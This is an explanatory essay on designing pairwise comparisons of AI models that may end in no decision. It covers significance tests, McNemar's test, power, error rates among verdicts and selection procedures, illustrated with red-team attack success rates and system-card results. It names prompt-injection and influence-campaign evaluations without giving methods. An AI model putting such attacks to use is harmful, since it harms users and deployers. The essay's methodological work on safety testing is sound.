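# Designing pairwise model comparisons that are allowed to return no decision

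## What does it mean for a comparison of two models to end with no decision?

In a pairwise model comparison, evaluators give two AI models the same test and use the results to judge which is better on some measure. In safety work the measure is often an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce an unwanted behaviour. Developers publish such comparisons in system cards, the documents released with a model. Customers and regulators use the comparisons to choose between models or to check that a new version is no worse than the old one.

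A comparison of two models ends, or should end, with no decision when the data don't support a verdict, either that one named model is better on the measure or that the two are practically equivalent. The models may still differ, perhaps by a lot. Statisticians have long recognised this outcome. In *Three-Decision Methods*, Rice and Krakauer (2023) review tests with three possible answers (above, below, no decision) and credit Bahadur, writing in 1952, with the advice to reserve judgement when a result is not significant.

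### The measured difference and the true one

In a hypothetical comparison, a red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) sends each of 500 attack prompts once to model A and once to model B, then counts the successful attacks.

| | Succeeds against B | Does not succeed against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against A | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Does not succeed against A | 18 | 431 | 449 |
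| Total | 38 | 462 | 500 |

The attack success rate is 10.2% (51/500) for A and 7.6% (38/500) for B. An evaluator who always had to name a winner would conclude from these rates alone that B is safer by 2.6 percentage points.

A buyer or a regulator, though, mostly wants to know how the models compare on attacks that nobody has tried yet. The true difference is the gap over the whole population of such prompts, which nobody observes. The 2.6 points are an estimate from one sample, and another 500 prompts would give a different estimate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) states the assumption this requires, that the prompts are a random sample from some larger population. Someone who cares only about the gap on these exact prompts doesn't need a test.

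To measure the uncertainty, score each prompt +1 if the attack works only against A, −1 if it works only against B, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (31 − 18)/500 = 0.026, the same 2.6 points. Since 49 of the squared scores are 1 and the rest are 0, the variance of the scores is 49/500 − 0.026², or about 0.0973. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate like this one and the true difference, follows from it:

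$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{0.0973/500} \approx 0.0140$$

That is 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about −0.1 to 5.3 points.

The "95%" describes the procedure. If the red team repeated the exercise many times with fresh prompts, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference. People often take it for the probability that this one interval does, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The factor 1.96 comes from that curve.)

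A significance test turns the same calculation into a yes-or-no answer. The evaluator assumes the true difference is zero, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, and rejects that assumption if the probability, called the p-value, is below a chosen significance level, usually 5%. A two-sided test at 5% rejects exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. Here the interval includes zero, so the comparison ends with no decision.

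A two-sided test counts a gap in either direction, so the 5% splits into 2.5% for wrongly calling A worse and 2.5% for wrongly calling B worse. A one-sided test puts the whole 5% on one direction, which the evaluator has to name in advance. In the example, the gap is 1.86 standard errors from zero, short of the two-sided threshold of 1.96 but past the one-sided threshold of 1.645. An evaluator who had committed beforehand to testing only whether A is worse would therefore conclude from the same table that it is. Picking the direction after looking at the table doubles the error rate to 10%. Rice and Krakauer work mainly with the two-sided form because they think an analyst should almost always be open to a result in either direction. That seems right for two models when nobody knows which is safer.

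### Why 49 prompts settle the direction

Both success rates include the 20 prompts that worked against both models, and these cancel in the subtraction: (31 + 20)/500 − (18 + 20)/500 = 13/500. The 431 prompts that worked against neither model add nothing to either rate. The difference therefore comes only from the 49 discordant pairs, the shared prompts on which exactly one model failed. If the two true rates were equal, each discordant pair would be as likely to count against A as against B. Whether the data show which model has the higher true rate therefore depends on whether 31 heads in 49 tosses of a fair coin would be surprising.

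This is McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the exact version, which calculates the probability directly from the coin-toss formula instead of approximating it with a bell curve, so it works even when there are few discordant pairs. For 31 against 18, the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.085, which again gives no decision at the 5% level.

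*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states that pairs on which both sides agree carry no information about a difference. This is true of the direction of the difference, but its size also depends on the number of agreements, because they count toward the denominator. A split of 31 to 18 among 5,000 prompts would give the same coin-toss result, but a gap of only 0.26 percentage points.

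In borderline cases, the result also depends on the choice of method. Had one more prompt succeeded only against A, making it 32 to 18, the simple interval would just have excluded zero, while the exact test would still have given a p-value of 0.065. The same thing happens with real data. Kotawala compares two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The approximate McNemar test gives p = 0.049 and the exact one p = 0.054. An evaluator who sees both results before choosing a test can pick the more convenient one, so the plan should specify which test to use.

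### What pairing buys, and what 500 prompts can detect

The red team could also have run an unpaired comparison, with 500 prompts for A and a different 500 for B. The variances of the two rates would then add, with no covariance to subtract. With the same success rates, the standard error would be 1.8 points instead of 1.4, and the interval would run from about −0.9 to 6.1.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same prompts. If A and B failed independently, about 4 prompts in 500 would succeed against both on average, but the table has 20. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the usual unpaired formula requires a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired analysis. Bowyer and colleagues note that negatively correlated outcomes can make a paired interval wider, though they expect the correlation to be positive for two language models.

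Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Suppose the true difference really is 2.6 points and the models disagree on about one prompt in ten, as here. A two-sided 5% test on 500 shared prompts then has a power of about 46%, so it would miss the difference slightly more often than it found it. For the conventional 80%, the required number of prompts is

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.312}{0.026}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}130,$$

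where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the +1, 0 and −1 scores. An unpaired design would need about 1,880 prompts for each model.

Kotawala divides the number of prompts in a benchmark by the number needed for the observed gap, and calls the gap unresolved if the ratio is below one. In the example, the ratio is 0.44. Of the 40 leaderboard pairs, 11 were unresolved. A gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors to count as resolved, compared with 1.96 for ordinary significance, so some unresolved pairs would still pass a normal test. Kotawala adds that an unresolved gap does not mean the models are equal, and that the ratio is a guide to benchmark design and cannot show whether a ranking is true.

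This arithmetic relies on the central limit theorem, which is unreliable for small test sets. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known true success rates and counted how often the standard intervals contained the truth. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse with 30 or 10. The problem is clearest when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%, as it often is in safety tests. If no attack succeeds in 20 attempts, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain to resist every attack. For a single model's rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0 to about 16%. They decline to name a sample size above which the standard formula is safe. It is probably adequate for the example with 500 prompts, but the direction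 of that result depends on 49 discordant pairs, and a stronger pair of models might produce only five.

### Four results that resemble a draw

A tie is the result of a single prompt or a single vote. A and B tied on 451 of the 500 prompts, and a person who likes two answers equally also records a tie. A comparison with many ties can still reach a clear verdict. If B had won 45 of the 49 discordant pairs, there would be no reasonable doubt that A is worse, even with the 451 ties.

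"No decision", by contrast, describes the comparison as a whole. The red team has collected its data, and the data are consistent with A being slightly safer than B but also with B being considerably safer than A.

Concluding that two models are practically equivalent takes evidence of its own. The evaluator first fixes a margin, the smallest difference that matters for the decision, and then has to show that the true difference lies inside it. With a margin of 2 points, the example doesn't show equivalence, since the interval reaches 5.3. Published reports easily confuse equivalence with no decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes attacks that hide instructions in what a model reads while operating a computer. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against the earlier Claude Opus 5. The card calls the two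 comparable because the difference is "not distinguishable from noise", which justifies only a result of no decision. Even if we treat the attempts as independent, these counts are compatible with a true rate for Fable 5.1 anywhere from about one twenty-sixth of Opus 5's to about 2.4 times it. The real uncertainty is larger still because the attempts came from only 14 scenarios. Both rates may well be too low for the gap to matter, but showing that requires a margin, and the card gives none.

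Finally, an evaluator may refuse to compare two models because the measurement is invalid. The same system card reports a test in which a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran simulated influence campaigns on social media. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because scores were close to the test's maximum and the targets were simulated users instead of people. More runs of the same test would not have fixed these problems, whereas more prompts would help decide between A and B. Anthropic was comparing the model with a threshold, not a second model, but the same distinction applies to comparisons between models.

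### How published comparisons report differences

The system card's election-integrity test shows how noise can produce an apparent winner. Simulated users try over several turns to get help with election-related abuse, and the score is the share of conversations in which the model behaves appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 scored 93% (± 5), Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both 91% (± 4), Mythos 5.1 90% (± 5) and Claude Fable 5 88% (± 6). All five intervals overlap, yet the table marks the top score in bold. Several other tables in the card carry a note that the bold type ignores the margin of error, but this one does not. The best and worst scores differ by 5 points, and treating the samples as independent gives that difference an interval of roughly −3 to 13. The card also indicates that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, so the highest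 and lowest scores may be two measurements of nearly the same thing. Anthropic's text is more cautious than the bold type and describes the new model only as in line with recent ones.

Two models may differ even when their intervals overlap. Suppose two independent rates have the same standard error, s. Their separate 95% intervals overlap until the rates are 3.92s apart, but the interval for the difference already excludes zero at 2.77s, because independent errors partly offset each other. When both models answer the same prompts, this second threshold is usually lower still. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) includes an example from its tests of models on 546 patient descriptions. The intervals for Gemini and Grok overlap, but Gemini alone was right on 17 descriptions and Grok alone on 6, which gives p = 0.035. Correcting for the four comparisons made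 on the same data raised p to 0.104, so the comparison ended with no decision because of the correction, not the overlap.

Some comparisons are reported without intervals. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%, and calls the first result "below" the second. A rough calculation that treats each rate as 112 independent trials gives an interval of 0.2 to 15.9 points for the gap. Anthropic's conclusion may be correct, but the interval barely excludes zero, the test set is small, and the Opus 5 figure averages two settings of the model. Because both models faced the same tasks, readers could check the conclusion if they knew how many tasks each model refused that the other did not.

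OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, on requests combining text and images, the new model's performance "generally improved" on its predecessor's and that the regression on hateful content is "not statistically significant". The sentence reports statistical significance only for the regression, not for the improvements.

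## Which errors does a test with three possible answers control?

In a three-decision test, the evaluator declares A better, declares B better, or makes no decision. The test limits the risk of a wrong-direction error, which is declaring the worse model better. An evaluator who makes no decision cannot make that error. Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009) point out in *Collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework* that the only possible mistake is then to have wasted resources on an inconclusive study.

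In Lehmann's 1950 description of the three-decision problem, the middle answer was to accept that the true value lies in a central region. For two models, this comes close to declaring them equivalent. In 1952 Bahadur replaced this answer with reserving judgement, and remarked that researchers already used the two-sided t-test (a standard test for a difference between two averages) in this way. Rice and Krakauer take their case for reserving judgement from Bohrer (1979), who argued that a test that must always name a direction is right barely more than half the time if the true difference is small enough.

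In 1997, Hunter objected that nobody had adopted the scheme in the 35 years since it first appeared. Hurlbert and Lombardi reply that most researchers follow it without naming it. But their own paper includes a survey of ecology articles that reported a non-significant result, and 47% of those from 2001–2002 and 63% of those from 2005 interpreted it as "no effect".

### Half the error rate on each side, or all of it

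Taken literally, a traditional two-sided test can only reject the claim that two quantities are equal, without showing which is larger. Kaiser called this "a sterile way to do business" in 1960, as quoted in *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter* (McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson, 2017). His alternative runs two one-sided tests on the same data, one in each direction, at the usual 2.5% each. The level is 2.5% rather than 5% because, if the true difference is zero, a verdict in either direction is wrong, and the two error probabilities add up to 5%.

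Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, dismiss exact equality as unrealistic. If the models differ, only one of the two verdicts can be wrong, so the error rates of the two one-sided tests don't need to be added and each test can use the full 5%. For the same stated error rate, their test is more likely to detect a real difference than one that splits the 5% between the two directions.

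The two rules disagree about the red-team example. For the 31 to 18 split of discordant pairs, the exact one-sided probability is about 4.3%. Kaiser's test gives no decision because its threshold is 2.5%, while Jones and Tukey's test, with a threshold of 5%, concludes that B is better. An evaluator could describe either test as being "at the 5% level", so a report should state which rule it used.

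Picking the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data, as Jones and Tukey's rule might appear to do, doubles the error rate only when the true difference is exactly zero. For any other difference, their rule keeps the wrong-direction error rate at or below 5%, and Kaiser's rule keeps it at or below 2.5%. If exact equality is impossible, Kaiser's test at 5% is the same as Jones and Tukey's test at 2.5%, and the remaining choice is how much risk of a wrong direction to accept.

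### Can two models be exactly equal?

Tukey argued in 1991 that any two treatments differ in some decimal place, and Jones and Tukey later wrote of "the fiction of the null hypothesis". McDaid and colleagues respond with cases where exact equality is plausible. An electron and an anti-electron have the same mass according to well-accepted physics, and exactly half of the decimal digits of π may be odd.

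Tukey is almost certainly right about two separately trained models, because their success rates over a large population of attacks are very unlikely to be exactly equal. But some safety comparisons involve systems that may be identical on the measure. A developer may serve the same weights under two names, or update a filter that none of the test prompts trigger. Two models may also both have a true attack success rate of zero because the same outer safeguard blocks every attack of the kind tested. In these cases, Jones and Tukey's rule at 5% produces a false winner up to 10% of the time.

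The distinction between a tiny difference and exact equality matters less in practice than in the argument. If the true difference is a millionth of a percentage point, the rule still gives a verdict about 10% of the time, and about half of those verdicts are right by luck. Jones and Tukey count that half as correct, but if the models were exactly equal, every verdict would be an error. A correct verdict about such a small difference is of no use to a buyer, which is a reason to set a margin.

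McDaid and colleagues propose a compromise with five possible decisions, which lets the evaluator make a weaker statement when the evidence is weaker. In the table, z is the observed difference divided by its standard error and is positive when A did worse.

| z | Statement at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Above 1.96 | B is safer than A |
| 1.645 to 1.96 | B is at least as safe as A |
| −1.645 to 1.645 | None |
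| −1.96 to −1.645 | A is at least as safe as B |
| Below −1.96 | A is safer than B |

The overall error rate is at most 5%, whether the models are equally safe or one is safer. If they are equally safe, both "at least as safe" statements are true, and only the two strict statements are wrong, at 2.5% each. If B is safer, only the two statements in favour of A are wrong. Making either one requires a z below −1.645, which happens less than 5% of the time. The same holds in reverse if A is safer.

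In the example z is 1.86, so the evaluator could state that B is at least as safe as A. An evaluator who rules out exact equality can also state that B is safer, which is Jones and Tukey's verdict. The weaker statement might be enough for a buyer choosing between two models at the same price, but a developer who wants to advertise an improvement would need the stronger one.

The weaker statement also takes less data. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the threshold plus 0.84 (the term that gives 80% power), so the relative saving is

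$$1 - \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2 \approx 21\%.$$

To detect a true difference of 2.6 points in the example, the evaluator would need about 890 shared prompts instead of 1,130, a reduction of about 21%. McDaid and colleagues calculate that the reduction falls to 14% at 99% power, or at 80% power with an error rate of 1% instead of 5%. Their formulas assume large samples.

### How likely is no decision?

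The probability of no decision depends on one ratio, the true difference δ divided by the standard error of the estimate. Call it r. Over repeated samples, z follows a bell curve centred on r with a standard deviation of 1. The test gives no decision whenever z falls between −c and c, where c is the threshold, so

$$P(\text{no decision}) = \Phi(c - r) - \Phi(-c - r), \qquad r = \frac{\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

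Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The threshold c is 1.96 for Kaiser's rule at 5% and 1.645 for Jones and Tukey's. The test returns the right direction with probability Φ(r − c) and the wrong direction with probability Φ(−c − r). The results below are for 500 shared prompts and a standard error of 1.4 points.

| r | True difference (points) | No decision, c = 1.96 | Right direction, c = 1.96 | Wrong direction, c = 1.96 | No decision, c = 1.645 |
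|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | none possible | none possible | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 92% | 7.2% | 0.7% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 83% | 17% | 0.15% | 74% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 48% | 52% | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 15% | 85% | under 0.001% | 9% |

In the row for zero, neither model is better, so the remaining 5% or 10% of comparisons end with one model wrongly called better, though not with the worse model chosen over the better one.

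Doubling r, the true difference divided by its standard error, takes four times as many prompts, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. If the true difference is 1.4 points, the chance of no decision is 83% with 500 prompts, 48% with 2,000, and 15% with 4,500. These figures use the normal approximation. An exact test on a small number of discordant pairs gives no decision somewhat more often, because win counts are whole numbers and usually can't match the threshold exactly.

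An evaluator planning a test has to put an assumed true difference into the formula. Putting in the observed difference afterwards doesn't help the evaluator judge how far to trust the result. In the example, it gives a power of about 46%, which the evaluator could calculate from the p-value alone. Rice and Krakauer show that the same holds in a Bayesian analysis. Once the analyst knows the probability that the verdict points the wrong way, estimating power adds no information about whether it does. Kotawala's ratio of available to required prompts has the same limitation, since it equals (z/2.80)².

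*Controlling Type III Errors* explains that someone can correctly reject equality but get the direction wrong, and that the usual definition of power for a non-directional test includes the probability of this error. At r = 0.5, the conventional power is 7.9%, of which 0.7 percentage points are wrong-direction errors.

### Why the error among verdicts can be higher

If 1,000 comparisons all have a true difference of half a standard error, Kaiser's rule at 5% leaves about 921 with no decision, 72 with a verdict for the better model and 7 with a verdict for the worse one. The wrong-direction error rate over all comparisons is 0.7%, well within the guarantee. But 7 of the 79 verdicts are wrong, so readers face an error rate of about 9% if the evaluator publishes only the verdicts.

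The share of verdicts that are wrong grows as the difference between the models shrinks. It is below 1% at r = 1 and about 39% at r = 0.1, and it approaches 50% as r approaches zero, because a verdict about two nearly equal models is close to a coin toss. Jones and Tukey's lower threshold produces more verdicts at r = 0.5, and about 11% of them are wrong.

The statisticians Gelman and Tuerlinckx call this share the type S error rate (S for sign). According to the blog Replication Index, Gelman's criticism is a misunderstanding of hypothesis testing, since a significant result already licenses a conclusion about direction. The three-decision test does permit that conclusion, but its guarantee covers all comparisons, including those that return no decision, and sets no limit on the share of wrong verdicts among those given. This distinction matters a lot when most true differences are well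 below one standard error, as they may be for a developer who compares many small updates of one model.

*Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) describes a simulation of a long series of tests, half of them on effects that are exactly zero. Among the tests with p-values near 0.05, at least 22%, and typically more than half, are tests of a zero effect. Berger adds that the argument works equally well for a small interval around zero. If half of a developer's comparisons were between practically identical models, a p-value near 0.05 would be poor grounds for naming a winner.

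To control the share of verdicts that are wrong, an evaluator has to treat the comparisons as a group. Rice and Krakauer describe a rule that weighs this share against the share of comparisons left undecided. The rule is a Bayesian version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries. The evaluator sorts m comparisons from the strongest evidence to the weakest, then finds the last one whose p-value, or its Bayesian counterpart, is below its position in the list times α/m, where α is the error level. That comparison and all those above it get verdicts. With ten comparisons and α at 5%, a single verdict would need a value below 0.5%, while ten verdicts would only need the largest value to be below 5%.

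### The price of a wrong direction and the price of silence

So far the 5% has been a convention. Rice and Krakauer derive the threshold from costs instead. A correct verdict costs nothing, a wrong direction costs 1, and no decision costs α/2 whichever model is better. Let p be the probability, after seeing the data, that the model in the lead is actually the worse one. (This is a Bayesian probability, so it also depends on a prior, meaning what the evaluator believed about the difference beforehand.) Declaring the leader better has an expected cost of p, and saying nothing costs α/2. The evaluator should therefore give a verdict only if

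$$p < \alpha/2.$$

At α = 5%, this matches Kaiser's rule in large samples and implies that a wrong direction is 40 times as bad as no decision. Jones and Tukey's threshold implies 20 times. In the red-team example, a prior that treats all differences as equally likely gives p ≈ 3.1%, so a verdict for B is worth giving only if a wrong direction is less than about 32 times as bad as no decision. An evaluator can debate this ratio with a customer or a regulator, which is hard to do with a significance level.

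An evaluator can treat one wrong verdict as worse than the other. If B is a new version and a wrong verdict in its favour would put a more dangerous model into use, the evaluator might count that error as 100 times as bad as returning no decision, and a wrong verdict for A as 20 times as bad. A verdict for B would then need p below 1%, and a verdict for A would need p below 5%.

The earlier arithmetic gave 9% wrong verdicts, although each verdict is supposed to have less than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The 9% applies to comparisons whose true difference is always half a standard error, while the 2.5% assumes a flat prior, which does not account for the possibility that small differences are common. An evaluator might know from past comparisons that true differences between such models centre on zero with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the same as the standard error here. The effective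 z then falls from 1.86 to 1.86/√2 ≈ 1.32, and the probability that B is actually the worse model rises from 3.1% to about 9%. With that prior, z would have to exceed 2.77 for a verdict. The protection against wrong verdicts therefore depends on how good the prior is, and a developer with few past comparisons may not have a good one.

The same losses determine when a test is not worth running. The average loss is W + (α/2)(1 − V), where W is the wrong-direction rate and V is the share of comparisons that end in a verdict. Never giving a verdict has a loss of α/2, so the test is worse when W/V, the error rate among verdicts, exceeds α/2. Rice and Krakauer call such a test "futile". An ordinary 5% test is futile when its power is below 12%, which in the example means a true difference of less than about 1.1 points. They also suggest, following Shafer, that a test is worthwhile if it reduces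 the average loss to a fifth of the loss from never giving a verdict. That takes about 80% power, which gives some justification for the conventional 80% target.

A borderline verdict is weak evidence that the test was worthwhile. In an example from Rice and Krakauer, the Bayesian counterpart of the p-value is 0.046, just low enough for a verdict. The probability that the test was futile is still 11% to 12%, depending on sample size, and the probability that it was worthwhile is at most 21%. With a value of 0.005 and a large sample, these probabilities become 2.1% and 50.1%.

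Rice and Krakauer's main example is a trial of two ways to guide treatment for septic shock, with 424 patients. Mortality was lower with the new method (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.02, two-sided p = 0.06). The investigators concluded that the new method did not reduce mortality, while critics insisted that it clearly did. Rice and Krakauer reanalysed the data with three different priors and reached no decision with any of them. Jones and Tukey's rule at 5% would have favoured the new method, since the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. Lives are at stake whichever method is chosen, so it is hard to see why either threshold should apply automatically.

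### A test that reports its own chance of error

In the tests above, the evaluator fixes the error rate in advance, so it is the same for a narrow win as for a large one. Wolpert's *Testing Simple Hypotheses* illustrates this with four measurements whose true average is either −1 or +1. The test chooses whichever value is closer to the observed average, and its error rate is 2.5% whichever value is true. An observed average of 0.1 barely favours +1 and an observed average of 1.0 favours it overwhelmingly, but the stated error rate is the same for both.

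A conditional frequentist groups possible results by the strength of their evidence and calculates the error rate within each group. An average of 0.1 is grouped with −0.1, which is equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. If the truth is −1, 31% of the results in this pair are 0.1 and lead to the wrong choice. For 1.0 and −1.0, the figure is 0.034%. A Bayesian who began with equal odds would calculate the same probabilities of being wrong. Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994) proved in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test* that a suitable grouping makes the two calculations agree whenever the test is between two fully specified hypotheses. If the data are B times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and the prior odds are equal, the probability of error is B/(1 + B) when the first is rejected and 1/(1 + B) when it is accepted. The evaluator's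 reason for stopping data collection does not affect these figures.

The agreement can require a no-decision region. When the two hypotheses are not symmetric, some weak results are paired only with others on the same side of the rejection threshold, where the test would accept the first hypothesis. Accepting it for these results would be wrong every time the second hypothesis was true, so Wolpert recommends deferring judgement. In symmetric problems, like the one with −1 and +1, the region disappears.

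Berger considers the no-decision region of little importance because data that fall in it would be inconclusive anyway. Such data aren't always rare, though. In one of his examples, a measurement between 0 and 1 is evenly spread under one hypothesis and tends towards 0 under the other. If Wolpert's rule rejects the even spread whenever it is the less probable hypothesis, the rule gives no decision between 0.25 and 0.5. A quarter of results fall there if the measurement really is evenly spread. For those results, the even spread has a probability of only 50% to 59%, so Berger is right that the evaluator loses little by making no decision.

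Model comparisons fit this framework less easily, because the evaluator has to specify the size of the difference. Suppose the two hypotheses for the red-team example are that A or B is worse by about 2 points, which correspond to 60:40 and 40:60 splits of the discordant pairs. The problem is symmetric, so the test always names a winner. It chooses B as the safer model and reports an error probability of 0.5%. If the hypotheses are 1 point in either direction, the same data give 6.9%. The first figure is lower because the 2-point hypotheses exclude the smaller differences that make the comparison hard.

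For evaluators who would rather withhold a verdict than report one with a high chance of error, Berger suggests using an ordinary 5% rejection region for each hypothesis and giving no decision between the two regions. With 2-point hypotheses, the result is undecided only at 24 or 25 discordant pairs against A. With 1-point hypotheses, the undecided range widens to 21 to 28. As the assumed difference shrinks towards zero, the range becomes 19 to 30, which is Jones and Tukey's rule. The observed count of 31 falls just outside that range.

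## How large must a difference be before it is worth a verdict?

With enough prompts, an evaluator can establish the direction of almost any difference, even one that no buyer would care about. Setting a margin guards against this. True differences smaller than the margin form the indifference zone, where it doesn't matter which model a buyer chooses. Experimenters originally used the margin to decide how much data to collect, and then always picked a winner, so having a margin doesn't automatically allow for a no-decision outcome.

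### Bechhofer's sample size

In *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means* (1954), Bechhofer proposed that the experimenter choose a margin δ and a required probability of picking the best option whenever it leads by at least δ. These two numbers determine the sample size. The experimenter collects that many observations of each option and picks the one with the best average. The standard analysis at the time tested whether several averages were all equal. Milton and Rizvi point out in *On Computation of Integrals for Selection from Multivariate Normal Populations* (1989) that this is often inadequate for someone who wants to find the best drug or fertiliser.

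Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, derive the formula for any number of options. For two models, suppose each gets n prompts of its own and each result has variance σ². The measured difference then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If A's true failure rate is higher than B's by exactly δ, the evaluator correctly picks B with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right).$$

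For a probability of at least 95%, the fraction in brackets has to be at least 1.645, because 95% of a standard bell curve lies below that value. Solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.645^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 2.706 \times 0.09}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}218.$$

These figures are for a margin δ of 2 points and two models with failure rates near 10%, which makes the variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Any gap larger than the margin makes the correct choice more likely, so the evaluator only has to plan for a gap of exactly δ. Kim and Nelson call the procedure "essentially a power calculation".

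The formula requires a rough idea of the failure rates. Without one, about 3,380 prompts per model would be enough, because the variance of a yes-or-no result is never above 0.25. *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) describes a simple method that also avoids the bell-curve approximation. It works for any scores between 0 and 1, but here it would need about 21,900 prompts per model. Fewer prompts are needed if both models answer the same ones. In the red-team example, the variance of the paired scores (0.0973) replaces 2σ² in the formula, and about 660 shared prompts are enough.

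An ordinary two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 3,530 prompts per model to detect the same 2-point gap. That is nearly three times Bechhofer's number, because the test also limits how often it names a winner between equal models. Bechhofer's procedure has no such limit and never abstains. With 1,218 prompts per model, the evaluator picks the better model 95% of the time if the true gap is 2 points, 79% if it is 1 point and 66% if it is half a point. If the models are equal, the evaluator picks each one half the time. This is fine for a buyer who has to choose one model and doesn't care about gaps below 2 points, but it is a poor basis for claiming in a system card that B is safer.

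### Keeping both models

Gupta's subset selection (1956) lets the evaluator keep more than one option. Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, describe the goal as a subset that includes the best option with at least a chosen probability and is otherwise as small as possible. For two models and a probability of 95%, the evaluator always keeps the leader and drops the other model only if it trails by more than 1.645 standard errors. Otherwise the evaluator keeps both, which amounts to no decision.

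This is Jones and Tukey's rule at 5%, so in the red-team example the evaluator keeps only B. If each model had received a separate set of 500 prompts, the cut-off would have been about 3 points, more than the measured gap of 2.6, and the evaluator would have kept both.

Gupta's rule works at any sample size and needs no margin, but a very large test can eliminate a model for trailing by a tenth of a point. Chen and Zhang combine the two approaches in *An Integrated Selection Formulation for the Best Normal Mean*. If the best option leads by at least the margin, a selection is correct only if it contains that option alone. Inside the indifference zone, any subset that contains the best option is correct. Verheijen (1996), in *Combining two classical approaches for statistical selection*, also generalises both approaches, by adding a "preference threshold" to subset selection.

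For two models, an evaluator can meet both of Chen and Zhang's requirements at 95% by naming a winner only when the measured gap is more than half the margin. With a 2-point margin, this takes about 4,870 prompts per model, four times as many as Bechhofer's procedure. The extra prompts allow the evaluator to abstain, which will rarely happen when the true gap is at least as large as the margin. Naming a winner still doesn't establish that the true gap exceeds the margin, since a true gap of 1 point would produce a winner about half the time.

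### A good choice instead of the correct one

Bechhofer's guarantee applies only if the true gap is at least as large as the margin. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, note that it doesn't cover gaps inside the indifference zone. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016), in *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best*, object that decision makers don't know the true gap when they set the margin, so they can't tell whether the guarantee applies. A cautious evaluator might therefore set the margin well below the smallest difference they care about, to make the guarantee more likely to apply, and end up collecting far more data than the decision needs.

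They recommend guaranteeing a good selection instead. Whatever the true gaps are, the evaluator should have at least a 95% chance of picking an option that is less than δ worse than the best. The margin δ is then how much the buyer is willing to lose.

With two models, the two guarantees are equivalent, because either choice is good if the gap is below the margin and only the correct choice is good if it is above. Eckman and Henderson construct a procedure that satisfies Bechhofer's guarantee but not theirs, but it needs at least three options because it picks one of the worse-looking ones whenever the top two are close. With two, their argument changes what the evaluator can claim, not the sample size. After picking B by Bechhofer's procedure, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that B is less than 2 points worse than A. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking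 Population Means*, strengthened this guarantee by subtracting the measured lead from the bound. If B leads by half a point, the bound falls to 1.5 points.

Eckman and Henderson concede that their guarantee doesn't limit how bad a wrong choice can be. This matters little when Bechhofer's procedure compares two models. With 1,218 prompts per model, an evaluator would pick a model that is 4 points worse about once in 2,000 comparisons, and the average loss from picking the wrong model never exceeds about 0.2 points.

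Fan and colleagues remove the margin and keep collecting results until one option clearly leads. Their procedure may never stop if two options are exactly equal, so they offer an extra stopping rule with an error tolerance, which reintroduces a margin. They report that the average sample size typically depends little on this tolerance, so users can set it very small.

### Three claims, of which one is true

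None of these selection procedures can establish that two models are practically equivalent. The standard method for that is a pair of one-sided tests. With a 2-point margin, the evaluator tests the claim that A is worse by 2 points or more, and separately the claim that B is worse by that much. Rejecting both at the 5% level establishes practical equivalence. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2. Both claims can't be true, so at most one test can wrongly reject, and each can use the full 5% level.

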